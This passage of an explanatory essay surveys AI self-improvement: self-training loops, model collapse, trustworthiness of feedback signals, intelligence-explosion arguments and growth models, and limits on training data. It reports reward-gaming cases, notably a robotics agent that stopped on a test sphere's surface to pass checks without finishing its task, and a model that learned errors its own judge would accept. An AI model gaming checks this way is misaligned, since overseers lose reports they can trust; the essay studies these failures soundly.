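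The score fell in the fourth round. The smallest model tested, with 0.6 billion weights, peaked after one round. Huang and colleagues call the falling label accuracy a potential bottleneck, which seems right, although the timing alone doesn't prove that bad labels caused the drop. Still, following this training with human-labelled problems gave a score 2.35 points higher than training on those problems alone.

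Later systems have had similar trouble. In *Learning What to Practice* (2026), label accuracy fell from 83% to 65% over five rounds when the model explored freely. Adding a memory of what had caused its errors raised accuracy on the fifth-round questions to 72%. The memory also helped delay the peak in the model's mathematics score from round three to round five, but the score then declined. In *AERO* (2026), majority-vote labels were only 35% accurate by the fifth round, measured against the model DeepSeek-R1.

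The decline isn't universal. In *Easy Samples Are All You Need* (2026), the model starts from a small labelled set and then labels an existing pool of questions, gradually moving to harder ones. Its labels became more accurate each round. So R-Zero's problem is probably due in large part to its questions getting harder faster than the model improves. *MM-Zero* (2026), which applies a similar approach to models that handle images, reports scores still rising in the fifth round.

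A subtler failure occurs when the model writing the questions also supplies the answers. *False Frontiers* (2026) studies systems in which a proposer turns documents into questions with answers, and a solver trains on them. If the proposer misreads a document and the solver learns the same misreading, their answers match and the system counts this as success. The remedy is to split the documents into two sets and score each question with a solver trained only on the other set, which hasn't learned the same misreading. This raised accuracy by 8.8 points for a model with 4 billion weights and by 8.4 points for one with 9 billion.

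### Building hard answers from easy ones

R-Zero labels a hard question by asking the model that same question. *Compositional Self-Improvement* (Shin, Chen and colleagues, 2026) instead splits the question into easier ones. For example, a model may fail to answer when the person who issued the Royal Proclamation of 1763 died, but correctly answer that George III issued it and that George III died in 1820. Combining these two answers gives a label for the full question, and training on it teaches the model to answer the question directly.

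Tests of this idea used small models with 14 million weights. In one task, the model first learned to find routes through a single room. In each later round, a program joined the model's routes through separate rooms into a longer route, and the model trained on the result. Each round added another room. The model started at 99.4% accuracy on single rooms, and after twelve rounds it averaged 80.9% on grids of 2 to 13 rooms. Training on the model's direct answers to the larger grids instead produced little or no improvement.

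The results depended heavily on starting accuracy. A model that began at 79.9% on single rooms averaged only 19.4% on the larger grids, because errors compound when routes are joined. If mistakes are independent, joining ten routes gives a correct result 94% of the time for the stronger model and 11% of the time for the weaker one.

The rule for joining answers can also be wrong. Shin and colleagues built long sums by placing short ones side by side, which fails when a digit carries from one block to the next. For example, joining 11 + 22 = 33 with 60 + 45 = 105 gives 1160 + 2245 = 33105, but the correct answer is 3405. When they filtered out such cases, the model started improving again. It could still do sums with carries between blocks, probably because it had seen carries within blocks.

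Filtering worked less well in a third task, finding the longest run of a repeated symbol in a string. When two strings are joined, a run can cross the join and be longer than any run in either string. The joining rule never produces a correct label for such cases, and the model's accuracy on them fell to almost zero once the run was three symbols longer than the longest run in either part. Clean labels are therefore not enough if the data leaves out the cases the model most needs to learn. In all these tasks, people also chose how to split each problem.

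### Learning from an environment

An environment is anything that responds to a model's actions with results the model didn't write, such as a computer system, a simulator or a laboratory. The model can attempt tasks there and learn from the results by reinforcement learning. Yang and colleagues call such data "earned" through trial and error.

Unlike a majority vote, an environment can supply facts that are missing from the model's weights. The chemistry model from earlier could sample a thousand answers about which molecule a reaction yields, and the most common answer could still be wrong. Running the reaction would show which molecule it actually yields.

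David Silver, who led the work on AlphaZero, and Richard Sutton, a founder of reinforcement learning, argue for this approach in their well-known 2025 essay *Welcome to the Era of Experience*. They say that imitating people can't take a model far beyond what people already know, and that models have used most of the best human data in fields such as mathematics and coding. Experience doesn't have this limit, because an agent reaches new situations as it becomes more capable and can learn from them.

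Silver and Sutton want agents to learn over months or years instead of in short conversations. They also want rewards to come from measured consequences, such as a user's heart rate or exam results, instead of from a person's opinion of a proposed action, because a person who rates plans in advance will tend to mark down good ideas they don't recognise. They cite AlphaProof, DeepMind's theorem-proving system, as evidence. It started with about 100,000 proofs by people and generated 100 million more by interacting with a proof checker.

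AlphaProof is impressive, but its environment is unusually convenient because a proof checker gives quick, exact feedback using little computation. An agent that gives health advice might wait weeks for a user's heart rate to respond, and heart rate also changes for many other reasons. The argument for learning from experience is strong in principle, but AlphaProof's success is weak evidence of how fast an agent could learn from the physical world.

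Someone also has to turn the environment's response into a score. In their audit, Chen and colleagues describe a robotics system that accepted a change to its skills only after the change passed several tests. One test checked whether the robot had reached a target by drawing an invisible sphere around the target, and the agent learned to stop exactly on the sphere's surface. Over 123 rounds, changes kept passing the tests, but the robot never completed the task.

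### Model collapse

A model that trains on its own unchecked output can lose variety and accuracy from one generation to the next. This is called model collapse, and it occurs even in a very simple model.

Take *n* measurements from a bell curve. Fit a new bell curve by calculating the mean and variance of the measurements, then throw them away, draw *n* new ones from the fitted curve, and repeat. The calculated variance is the average squared distance from the sample's own mean. A sample always lies slightly closer to its own mean than to the true one, so the variance comes out slightly too small on average:

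$$\mathbb{E}\left[\sigma_k^2\right] = \left(\frac{n-1}{n}\right)^k \sigma_0^2$$

Here σ²ₖ is the variance after *k* rounds. With *n* = 100, each round loses 1% of the remaining variance on average, so after 100 rounds about 37% (0.99¹⁰⁰) of the original variance remains.

The narrowing affects rare values most. At the start, a value at least three standard deviations from the centre turns up about once in 370 draws. Once the variance has fallen to 37%, a value that far out turns up about once in 1.4 million, assuming the centre hasn't moved. Dividing by *n* − 1 instead of *n* corrects the bias, but a typical run still narrows because random errors multiply from round to round. For example, a 10% rise in variance followed by a 10% fall leaves 99% of the original variance.

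Ilia Shumailov and colleagues showed the same thing in language models in a 2024 paper in *Nature*. They trained each generation of a small model on text from the previous one. Rare content disappeared first, and later generations produced nonsense. The ninth-generation model continued a passage on church architecture with a list of jackrabbits in different colours.

Matthias Gerstgrasser and colleagues replied the same year that the result depends on throwing away the old data. In linear regression, they compared replacing the data each round with adding each new batch to everything collected so far. If *E* is the error of a model that trains only on real data, the errors at the *k*th model are

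$$\text{replace: } kE \qquad\qquad \text{accumulate: } \left(1 + \tfrac{1}{4} + \tfrac{1}{9} + \dots + \tfrac{1}{k^2}\right)E < 1.65E$$

The sum stays small because each new batch makes up a shrinking share of the data. The tenth batch is a tenth of the total, so its errors move the fit a tenth as much as they would if it were the only data, and it adds a hundredth as much squared error. By the hundredth model, replacing the data has multiplied the error by 100, while accumulating it has raised the error by less than 65%. Gerstgrasser and colleagues found the same contrast in small language models and image generators.

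Later results can look contradictory. According to *Screening Collapse under Recursive Synthetic Data* (2026), a 2025 analysis found that accumulation prevents collapse only under certain mathematical conditions. *The Deterministic Horizon* (2026) argues that keeping even 1% real data changes the outcome. *Context Collapse* (2026) cites a proof that as little as 0.1% synthetic data can stop a model from improving as its data grows.

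Much of the disagreement is about what counts as collapse. Gerstgrasser and colleagues asked whether errors grow without limit. *When Does Model Collapse Occur in Structured Interactive Learning?* (2026) calls it collapse if a model does significantly worse than it would with the same amount of natural data. By this stricter definition, a model can collapse even if its errors stay bounded. Self-improvement requires more than bounded errors, because the model also has to get better.

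These results mostly concern synthetic data that nobody has checked, and checking makes a large difference. *Statistical Analysis of Synthetic Data with Verification* (2026) cites experiments in which training on a verified subset of synthetic data worked much better than training on the unverified data and, in some settings, better than training on the full human-written set. Chen and colleagues' survey concludes that fully closed loops degrade, but that practical systems don't need to be fully closed. Nobody has established how much outside information is enough to prevent the degradation.

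The tasks a model generates for itself can also become less varied. When Huang and colleagues removed R-Zero's penalty for repetitive questions, the average mathematics score fell from 49.1 to 45.8.

### Which feedback can a system trust?

Chen and colleagues rank feedback signals in their survey from most to least reliable.

| Signal | Examples | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Formal verifier | Proof checker, type system | Covers few tasks |
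| Execution feedback | Program tests, compilers | Wrong work can pass incomplete tests |
| Learned judge | Reward model, language model as judge | Limited by the judge's own ability, and open to gaming |
| Self-assessment | Confidence, agreement among a model's own answers | Easiest to game |

Absolute Zero relies on code execution, while R-Zero relies on agreement among the model's own answers. Across the 1,250 papers, the systems with the strongest evidence of improvement tend to use signals near the top of the ranking. Chen and colleagues present this as a qualitative pattern, not a measured law. The pattern fits the evidence on label accuracy well, but the top signals come from mathematics and code, where models may improve more easily for other reasons.

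A reliable signal doesn't guarantee steady progress either. The survey describes code-writing models whose success rate rose and then collapsed, sometimes almost to zero, even though the reward came from a pass-or-fail check. *The Self-Improvement Problem* (2026) proves that no general procedure can accept every real improvement to a program and reject every false one. Exhaustive checking works if the evaluation and the number of proposals are both limited, but then the score on that evaluation can rise while true performance falls.

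In the Mirror Loop study, models criticised and revised their own answers for ten rounds with no outside feedback. New information per round fell by 55%, and the models mostly rephrased what they had already written. Adding a single verification step in the third round led them to produce new information again.

*More Convincing, Not More Correct* (Zhou, 2026) shows what can go wrong with a learned judge. A Qwen3 model with 4 billion weights answered school mathematics problems, judged its own answers, and trained to prefer the ones it had accepted. Zhou used the correct answers only to measure real accuracy. The model had to answer without writing out its reasoning, which held its accuracy to about 20%. After two rounds, the judge accepted 94% of the answers, up from 72%, while real accuracy went from 20.9% to 20.2%.

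At the start, this judge had the same error rates as the lenient checker in the worked example, accepting about 96% of right answers and 65% of wrong ones. If those rates had held, about 27% of the accepted answers would have been right, slightly above the model's average. But training rewarded whatever the judge accepted, so the model learned to make mistakes that the judge would miss. In one representative run, the judge came to accept 91% of wrong answers, so only about 21% of the accepted answers were right.

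Using other judges didn't solve the problem. Judges from the Llama and Gemma families also accepted more of the model's wrong answers after training, and a panel that required judges from three families to agree still passed 55% of them. When Zhou rewarded correct answers instead, accuracy rose by three points and the judge's acceptance rate didn't inflate, so the problem came from the judge, not the training method. The problem was much smaller when the model could reason in writing. Its accuracy was then 76% to 88%, and the gap between the judge's acceptance rate and accuracy was 9 to 13 points.

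The judge accepted 72% of wrong answers even when instructed to recompute the answer, but only 1.2% when it had to commit to its own answer before using the model's. A judge that works independently accepts a wrong answer only if it makes the same mistake.

This remedy depends on a judge that can solve the problems itself. In Zhou's experiment, the judge could solve about 93% of the problems the model had got wrong. A judge that could solve only 20% of the problems would reject roughly four in five right answers, and the system would lose the benefit of checking answers, which can be easier than finding them.

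## Why might self-improvement lead to an intelligence explosion?

Most of the self-training systems described so far stalled within a few rounds, and people then had to work out why. The argument for an intelligence explosion concerns a system good enough at AI research to work out the cause itself, and to get better at this with each new version.

### From Good's argument to explicit premises

In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), Good argued in a few sentences that an ultraintelligent machine could design still better machines. In *The Singularity* (2010), David Chalmers spelled this argument out as a chain of premises. He uses "AI" for a system at least as intelligent as an average human, "AI+" for one more intelligent than any human, and "AI++" for one as far beyond the most intelligent human as that human is beyond a mouse.

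1. Someone will build AI.
2. Once AI exists, AI+ will follow.
3. Once AI+ exists, AI++ will follow.
4. So AI++ will eventually exist.

Each line of Chalmers's argument holds only "absent defeaters", meaning disasters, a lack of motivation to build such systems, or active efforts to prevent them. He allows centuries for the first step and decades for each of the next two, so his version is much less dramatic than the popular one.

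He supports the second premise with the idea of an extendible method, a way of making AI that people can easily improve. Machine learning is extendible because people can improve the learning algorithm or continue the training, but copying a human brain into a computer isn't, because a more exact copy is no more intelligent.

The third premise needs a stronger assumption, which Chalmers calls the proportionality thesis. The thesis is that an increase in intelligence always brings a proportionate increase in the ability to design intelligent systems. If each generation is 10% more intelligent than the last, a hundredfold increase takes 49 generations. But if the first gain is 10% and each later gain is half the one before, the total gain never exceeds about 21%. The thesis only has to hold for enough generations to get from AI+ to AI++.

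Chalmers offers little evidence for this thesis. He points out that a fairly small difference in design ability between Alan Turing and an average person led to a huge difference in what they designed, since Turing designed a computer and the average person designed nothing of importance. David Thorstad (2024), in *Against the singularity hypothesis*, objects that this is a single observation from the start of computing, when the easy discoveries had not yet been made. The example also conflates intelligence with design ability, since many of Turing's contemporaries may have been more intelligent than he was and still couldn't have designed a computer. Both criticisms seem right, and they leave the thesis an open empirical question.

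Chalmers also gives a version of the argument that doesn't mention intelligence. It requires one capacity that amplifies itself, such as programming, and a second capacity that people care about and rises with the first. An explosion in programming ability would matter much less if scientific or political judgement didn't rise with it. This could happen with systems that train on automatically checked answers, since their gains have come mainly in mathematics and code. Chalmers thinks the most likely obstacle is motivational, because people or the AI systems may decide not to build the next generation.

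### Bostrom's ratio, and the Library of Congress

Nick Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence* describes the same process as a contest between effort and difficulty:

$$\text{rate of change in intelligence} = \frac{\text{optimization power}}{\text{recalcitrance}}$$

Optimization power is the quality-weighted design effort that goes into an AI system. Recalcitrance is the effort needed to raise the system's intelligence by one unit. Once the system contributes to its own design, optimization power rises with its intelligence, and an intelligence explosion follows if recalcitrance stays low.

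In Bostrom's best-known illustration, recalcitrance falls in inverse proportion to intelligence *I*. As Thorstad reports the results, intelligence doubles in 7.5 months, grows a thousandfold within 17.9 months and reaches infinity at 18. These figures match the equation

$$\frac{dI}{dt} = \frac{\ln 2}{18}\,(1 + I)\,I, \qquad I = 1 \text{ at the start}$$

where *t* is in months. In the bracket, 1 stands for constant human effort and *I* for the system's own. With human effort alone, intelligence would double every 18 months. Adding the system's effort takes it to infinity in the time that people would have needed for one doubling. The result depends almost entirely on the assumption about recalcitrance. If recalcitrance stayed constant instead, the same feedback would produce only exponential growth.

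One of Bostrom's reasons to expect low recalcitrance is that a system that has learned from a small database could improve by reading a much larger one, such as the whole Library of Congress, without anyone redesigning it. Thorstad answers that humanity already has the Library of Congress, and that it has helped us only to a limited extent. This answer is not fully convincing, because no individual has read more than a tiny fraction of the library, and a system that had read all of it could connect facts that no single person knows.

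A better objection is that developers have already done this through pretraining, which gives a language model a large share of all published text. A system can gain from reading the same text only once. Whether enough unread material remains is a separate question, but absorbing existing knowledge looks more like a single large step than a process that keeps accelerating.

### Does capability come from content or architecture?

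How much a system could improve by reading depends partly on how much a mind's abilities come from its content rather than its architecture, which Robin Hanson and Eliezer Yudkowsky debated in a series of blog essays in 2008. Hanson, an economist, argued that abilities come mostly from content, a vast stock of facts and methods that builds up piece by piece. He admired Cyc, a project whose staff had been entering common-sense knowledge into a computer by hand since the 1980s. Yudkowsky gave far more weight to architecture, the design that determines how a mind learns and reasons. Human brains are a few times larger than chimpanzee brains and broadly similar in design, yet humans have achieved vastly more.

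The two views predict different kinds of takeoff. If content dominates, even a brilliantly designed system starts out ignorant and has to collect knowledge from books, experiments and other systems at the pace each source allows. Rivals can collect or buy the same knowledge, so no project gets very far ahead. If architecture dominates, one good redesign makes the system better at using what it knows and at learning more, so a single project could get far ahead of the rest. The debate popularised the word "foom" for this second outcome. *The AI Explosion Might Never Happen* quotes a passage from the book of the debate that defines "fast" as weeks or hours rather than years or decades.

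Language models provide evidence for both sides. Their abilities depend on an enormous amount of content, which supports Hanson's view. But a general learning algorithm extracted that content from raw text, whereas Cyc's staff had to enter content by hand. Experiments on choosing data are also mixed. Better examples for the DCLM classifier led to a better model with no change to the model's design, whereas SEAL's model learned almost nothing from reading a passage until it also wrote study notes.

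A better procedure for choosing data is hard to classify as either content or architecture. Each document it finds is content, and usually brings only a small benefit. The procedure itself is more like architecture, because improving it makes every later search more productive. An explosion driven by data acquisition would therefore require repeated improvements to the procedure, not just more documents.

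### When does growth speed up?

METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, introduces a set of simple economic models in *Economics of recursive self improvement* (2026) to address whether AI progress will accelerate. Most such models concern the software feedback loop, which *Three types of intelligence explosion* describes as AI improving algorithms, data and other software techniques. Better training data therefore counts as a software gain.

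Let *A* be software efficiency, the amount of AI work that a fixed quantity of compute can do. If *A* doubles, the same chips can run twice as many copies of a given system. Let *L* be research input, which is the number of researchers at work, human or AI. A standard equation, adapted from a theory of economic growth that Charles Jones published in 1995, gives the proportional growth rate of software:

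$$\frac{1}{A}\frac{dA}{dt} = k\,L^{\lambda}A^{-\beta}$$

The constant *k* sets the units. The exponent λ (lambda) is at most 1 and accounts for duplicated work, since twice as many researchers usually make less than twice as much progress. The exponent β (beta) measures how much harder ideas become to find as software improves.

Suppose first that people do all the research and their number grows at a steady rate. Software can then grow steadily only if the growth of *L*, multiplied by λ, balances the growth of *A*, multiplied by β. Rearranging gives

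$$\frac{\text{growth rate of } A}{\text{growth rate of } L} = \frac{\lambda}{\beta} = r$$

So *r*, the returns to research, is the number of times software efficiency doubles when research effort doubles. (In steady growth, cumulative effort and current effort double equally often.)

Now suppose that AI systems do all the research on a fixed amount of compute, *C*. The number of AI researchers is then proportional to software efficiency, so *L* = *CA*, and the equation becomes

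$$\frac{1}{A}\frac{dA}{dt} = k\,C^{\lambda}A^{\lambda-\beta}$$

If λ is larger than β, or equivalently if *r* exceeds 1, the growth rate rises as *A* rises. Each doubling of software doubles the research workforce, and the larger workforce produces more than one further doubling. If *r* is below 1, software keeps improving, but more and more slowly.

As an example, take λ − β = 0.2 and suppose that the first doubling of software efficiency takes 12 months. Each doubling then takes 2^(−0.2), or 87%, as long as the one before:

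$$12 + 10.4 + 9.1 + 7.9 + \dots = \frac{12}{1 - 2^{-0.2}} \approx 93 \text{ months}$$

An infinite number of doublings would fit into less than eight years. If each doubling instead took 15% longer than the last, the total time would grow without limit.

| | λ − β = 0.2 | λ − β = 0 | λ − β = −0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length of each doubling, relative to the last | 87% | 100% | 115% |
| Length of the tenth doubling | 3.4 months | 12 months | 42 months |
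| Time to a thousandfold gain | 70 months | 120 months | 242 months |
| Further time to a millionfold gain | 17 months | 120 months | 968 months |

*Three types of intelligence explosion* equates the step from one numbered generation of GPT models to the next with a roughly thousandfold increase in effective compute. On these figures, if growth accelerates, the first such step from software alone takes almost six years and the second takes under a year and a half. If growth slows by the same degree, the second step takes about 81 years.

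*r* determines whether growth speeds up, but not how sharply. With λ = 1 and β = 0.8, *r* is 1.25. With λ = 0.5 and β = 0.3, it is 1.67. Both cases produce the first column of the table because λ − β is 0.2 in each.

The second equation also simplifies a lot. It assumes that AI does all the research, and it ignores the extra compute that more researchers would need for their experiments. And *A* measures efficiency, so what explodes is the amount of AI labour. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) treats the result as something of a lower bound, since AI researchers could work on making their successors more intelligent as well as cheaper to run. (That paper uses *r* for a different quantity, 1 + λ − β, which passes 1 at the same point.)

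### Why no real process follows the formula to its end

In the accelerating example, the 44th doubling takes less than a day. When that doubling begins, software would already be almost nine trillion times as efficient as at the start. Each doubling would have to take less time than the last, with no lower limit on how long a doubling takes.

The formula allows capability to reach infinity by a particular date because it treats improvement as continuous. In reality, a person or system has to design, train and test each new version before it can help build the next. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* calls the length of this cycle the generation time. If the generation time has a minimum, only a limited number of cycles fit into any period. Each cycle adds a finite amount, so capability can't become infinite by any particular date. For example, a system that starts at 2 and adds the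 square of its current capability in every cycle goes to 6, 42, 1,806 and then more than three million. This is far faster than exponential growth, but every value is finite.

Generation times differ enormously. A replacement for today's chip-making technology might take decades, better pretraining takes months, and an agent can rewrite its own harness in seconds. The quickest loops change only a small part of the system, so they probably run out of improvements soon if everything else stays the same.

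Growth would also slow as it approached a ceiling. The ceiling might come from the best possible algorithm for existing chips, a lack of training data on some subjects, or a flaw in the AI that began the process. The paper therefore considers it most plausible that progress would be exponential at a human pace, then accelerate as AI shortens the generation time, then settle into a much faster exponential once that time can't fall any further, and finally level off. The growth equation could describe the accelerating phase well even though growth would never reach the endpoint it predicts.

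### Estimates of r

Researchers estimate *r* by comparing how fast software has improved with how fast research input has grown. Genewein and colleagues' figure, cited earlier, is that better algorithms cut the compute needed for a given performance to about a third each year, which amounts to 1.58 doublings of efficiency a year. If research input also doubled each year, *r* would be about 1.6. If it tripled, *r* would be 1, and if it quadrupled, about 0.8. So a moderate error in measuring research input can reverse the conclusion about whether an explosion would occur.

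Research input is hard to measure because a headcount doesn't account for differences in researchers' ability or the compute they use in experiments. Efficiency is also hard to measure because a new method may help much more on one task than on another.

*The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, an article from the research group Epoch AI, gives estimates for computer vision, reinforcement learning and language models. Much of the probability lies above 1, but the ranges also include values below 1. The article describes the data on inputs and outputs as very imperfect.

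Forethought, a research group that studies the transition to advanced AI, has published two papers on the subject. *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be* uses a range for *r* from 0.4 to 3.6, with a middle value of 1.2. It estimates about a 60% chance that a software intelligence explosion would compress more than three years of AI progress into one year, and about a 20% chance that it would compress more than ten. Both papers draw heavily on 2024 estimates by Tamay Besiroglu and colleagues at Epoch AI, so Forethought's and Epoch AI's results aren't independent evidence.

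A middle value of 1.2 is weak support for an explosion when the range is this wide. More precise data wouldn't fully settle the question, because *r* could fall as good ideas run out, and an explosion depends on its value throughout the period of growth. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* concludes that a measurement above 1 over some range should count as limited evidence for an explosion.

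### Thorstad's objections

Thorstad gives five reasons to doubt that AI's general intelligence will grow at an accelerating rate until it exceeds the human level by several orders of magnitude. The most developed is that good ideas become harder to find. American regulators approved more than 40 drugs per billion dollars of research in the 1950s and fewer than one in the 2000s. Spending on agricultural research in developed countries rose by over 60% between 1971 and 1991, while growth in crop yields fell by 15%. Chip makers kept doubling the number of transistors on a chip every two years between 1971 and 2014, but the research effort this took rose 18-fold.

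AI researchers would face the same scarcity of easy discoveries as human ones, because the scarcity depends on the subject being studied. β represents this effect. But research productivity can decline even when *r* is high, as Thorstad's chip example shows. Doubling every two years for 43 years makes 21.5 doublings, while an 18-fold rise in effort is about 4.2 doublings. Dividing the first number by the second gives an *r* of about 5.

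The same calculation weakens one of Thorstad's criticisms of Bostrom, who had assumed that chips improved under a roughly constant research effort. Thorstad is right that the effort grew a great deal, but it grew so much more slowly than the number of transistors that Bostrom's equation would still give accelerating progress after the correction, at least for chips. Acceleration looks far less likely in drug discovery, and nobody knows whether AI research will resemble chip research or drug discovery once AI systems do most of it.

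Thorstad's second argument is that bottlenecks limit how much a process can speed up. If nine-tenths of a process becomes instantaneous and the last tenth stays as slow as before, the whole process is only ten times faster. Data and computing power are obvious candidates for the slow part. Human judgement is another. Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist, expects AI to take over any work that people can specify as a task, and people to keep the essential work in between, which is hard to formalise. The arithmetic is sound, but it only limits the speed-up. The limit depends on how much of AI research resists automation, which the arithmetic doesn't establish, and even a tenfold speed-up would be extraordinary.

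Physical limits make an infinite explosion impossible, as nearly everyone in this debate accepts. Thorstad notes that transistors are only about ten times as wide as an atom and that chip factories cost billions of dollars. These facts are strong evidence against a rapid explosion in hardware, but weaker evidence against one in software, which could run on existing chips. Chalmers argues that evolution is unlikely to have stopped just short of the highest possible intelligence, so there may be plenty of room above the human level.

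The fourth objection is that intelligence grows much more slowly than the resources used to increase it. Thorstad cites a 2022 survey by Neil Thompson and colleagues, in which exponential increases in compute brought only linear gains in chess, Go, protein folding, weather prediction and oil reservoir modelling. The number of transistors on the best chips rose 33-million-fold in 50 years, but few people would say computers became 33 million times as intelligent.

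The problem with this argument is that it depends on the choice of scale. Strength in chess and Go is usually measured in Elo points, a logarithmic scale on which every 400 points multiplies the odds of winning by ten, so a steady gain in Elo is an exponential gain in the odds. Thorstad invites his opponents to name a plausible measure of intelligence that grows exponentially. METR has since introduced one candidate, the time horizon, which is the length of tasks, measured by how long they take skilled humans, that a model completes with 50% success. It has grown exponentially or faster. However, it covers a limited range of computer work, and *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* points out that a time horizon could become infinite without the system matching human intelligence.

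The growth equation avoids the problem by counting researchers instead of measuring intelligence. Doubling software efficiency doubles the number of AI researchers even if none of them gets smarter. The difficulty is then in estimating λ, because a million copies of a mediocre researcher may contribute little more than a thousand copies would.

Thorstad's last point is that extraordinary claims require extraordinary evidence. This is a good objection to Bostrom's "fast" takeoff, which would last minutes, hours or days. The claim that *r* is slightly above 1, and that growth will accelerate through the next few doublings, is less extraordinary, because the estimates of *r* lie on both sides of 1. But Thorstad's point applies more strongly the further someone extrapolates that acceleration beyond the data.

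### Naam's case that the loop is too weak

Ramez Naam (2026), in *Where’s the “intelligence explosion”?*, argues that the best current data show the self-improvement loop is far too weak to sustain itself. Naam, a futurist and novelist who expects very rapid AI progress, calculates that the loop would need to be 5 to 10 times stronger just to break even, which puts its strength at 0.1 to 0.2 if 1 is the break-even point. At 0.2, an improvement worth 1 unit leads to another 0.2 units, then 0.04, and so on, so AI's help would increase the total by a quarter, to 1.25.

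In support of this view, Naam argues that AI does worse at real research than its benchmark scores suggest, and that higher scores bring sharply diminishing practical returns. Keeping up the present pace already takes exponentially more resources, so companies may need better AI just to avoid slowing down. Naam also saw no sign of runaway acceleration in September 2026, but two months later METR reported a marked speed-up at Anthropic.

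The best answer is that the loop may look weak today because people still do most of the research. Suppose AI does a tenth of it, and that each doubling of total research improves software by 1.25 doublings (*r* = 1.25). Doubling AI's output then raises total research by 10%, or about 0.14 of a doubling, which improves software by about 0.17 of a doubling. Anyone who measured the loop at this stage would find it about six times too weak to run away, near the lower end of Naam's range. If AI did all the research, the same loop would run away.

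This shows that a weak loop in a partly automated laboratory is compatible with a strong one later, and much depends on how far the present data reflect human work. It doesn't refute Naam, who asks whether even fully autonomous self-improvement would lead to an intelligence explosion. In *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement*, Dwarkesh Patel (2026) agrees with sceptics that current models lack basic learning abilities and that this makes them less productive, yet expects superintelligence by 2030. On that view, the loop could strengthen abruptly if a system learned to acquire knowledge on the job as people do.

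Naam concedes that forecasters have repeatedly underestimated AI progress and that the question needs better data. Noah Smith, who published the essay on his blog, found it cogent but thought it rested on a lot of assumptions. Both comments are fair and apply equally to the estimates that put *r* above 1.

### Fast progress without an explosion

Dramatic change is possible without an intelligence explosion, though much of the public debate assumes otherwise. Narayanan distinguishes several steps that people confuse, none of which guarantees the next: delegating tasks to AI, automating those tasks, automating a whole process, faster progress, recursive self-improvement and an intelligence explosion.

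An explosion requires the growth rate to keep rising. Suppose AI makes research ten times faster and the speedup then stays constant. If *A*(*t*) is the course progress would have taken with human researchers alone, the new course is *A*(10*t*), and every year brings a decade's worth of progress. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* uses this case to show that self-improvement could be dangerously fast even if the shape of the curve doesn't change.

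In the table above, if a process that doubles every 12 months is made ten times faster, it achieves a thousandfold gain every year. The accelerating process, which also starts with a doubling time of 12 months, takes almost six years to achieve its first thousandfold gain. It overtakes the steady process only about an hour and a half before the end of its 93 months, long after any real system would have stopped following the formula. For someone trying to prepare, the size of the initial speed-up could easily matter more than whether *r* is above or below 1.

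Smith (2026), in *Does it really matter if there's an intelligence explosion?*, has grown sceptical that the explosion is the right focus for discussions of AI safety. One reason, given in his introduction to Naam's essay, is that AI is already superhuman in many respects and will probably become strongly superhuman in most of them with or without an explosion. An explosion would still affect how much warning people get. Last year's rate of progress is a good guide to next year's if progress is steady, even if it is very fast, but in an explosion the rate is always higher than any that people have had the chance to prepare for.

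## Would a shortage of data slow the loop?

The growth equation in the last section has terms for researchers and compute but none for data. Yet a system may have to keep finding new text or observations to improve. If that supply grows too slowly, extra AI researchers may not keep software improving at the rate the equation assumes.

### What more text is worth

Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, trained more than 400 language models of different sizes on different amounts of text, then fitted a formula to the results:

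$$L(N,D) = E + \frac{A}{N^{\alpha}} + \frac{B}{D^{\beta}}$$

*L* is the model's loss at the end of pretraining, *N* is its number of weights, and *D* is the number of tokens it trained on. (*A* and β are unrelated to those in the growth equation.) *E* is the loss of a perfect predictor, which is above zero because even a perfect predictor can't always guess a writer's next word. The second term is the loss added by having a limited number of weights, and the third is the loss added by training on a limited amount of text.

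The two penalties shrink at similar rates, so the best way to use more compute is to increase the model and the text in equal proportion. Training compute is roughly 6*ND*, so a hundredfold increase in compute means ten times the weights and ten times the text. Hoffmann and colleagues tested this with Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion weights trained on 1.4 trillion tokens. It beat Gopher, which used the same compute but had four times as many weights and was trained on less than a quarter of the text.

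Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, reconstructed 240 of the data points from a chart in the original paper and found that the procedure used to fit the constants had stopped too early. The published value of β, 0.28, was also less accurate because it had been rounded from 0.2849. The table gives the data term with the unrounded constants and with the refitted ones.

| Constants | Data term at 15 trillion tokens | Data term at 300 trillion tokens | Fall in loss |
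|---|---|---|---|
| Original (*B* = 410.7, β = 0.2849) | 0.0724 | 0.0308 | 0.0416 |
| Refitted (*B* = 2085.43, β = 0.3658) | 0.0316 | 0.0106 | 0.0210 |

These losses use natural logarithms, so a fall of 0.0416 makes the actual next token only about 4% more probable on average. However, most of the loss is *E*, which no model can remove. For a model with a trillion weights trained on 15 trillion tokens, the two penalties add up to 0.107 with the original constants and 0.064 with the refitted ones. Training on twenty times as much text would therefore remove 33% to 39% of the avoidable loss.

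The formula also implies a floor. With a fixed amount of text, a larger model reduces the second term but never the third.

Multiplying the trends in hardware prices and spending that Genewein and colleagues report gives a 3.75-fold annual growth in compute. To follow Hoffmann and colleagues' recommendation, developers would need to increase their training text by the square root of that, about 1.9-fold a year.

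### How much text is left?

The best-known forecast, Epoch AI's *Will we run out of data?* (Villalobos, Ho and colleagues, 2024), estimates the usable stock of public human-written text at about 300 trillion tokens, with a 90% confidence interval of 100 trillion to 1,000 trillion. It gives an 80% chance that language models will fully use this stock between 2026 and 2032. Developers often train a smaller model on more text than the formula calls for, because it takes less compute to run. Doing this by a factor of five would use up the stock by 2027, and doing it by a factor of 100 would use it up by 2025.

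The same group had forecast in 2022 that high-quality text would run out by 2024. They revised this after other researchers showed that carefully filtered web pages can be better training data than curated books and papers, which raised the estimated stock fivefold. Researchers also showed that models can train on the same text several times, which raised the estimate another two- to fivefold.

As of late 2026, the published sizes of training sets are still far below 300 trillion tokens. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) describes a set of more than 32 trillion. Kili Technology, a company that sells data services, puts the set for the earlier DeepSeek-V3 at 14.8 trillion. *Kimi K2* (2025) gives 15.5 trillion, *Motif 3* (2026) 12.5 trillion and the *A.X K2 Technical Report* (2026) 8.2 trillion. The leading American laboratories rarely publish their figures, so larger sets may well exist.

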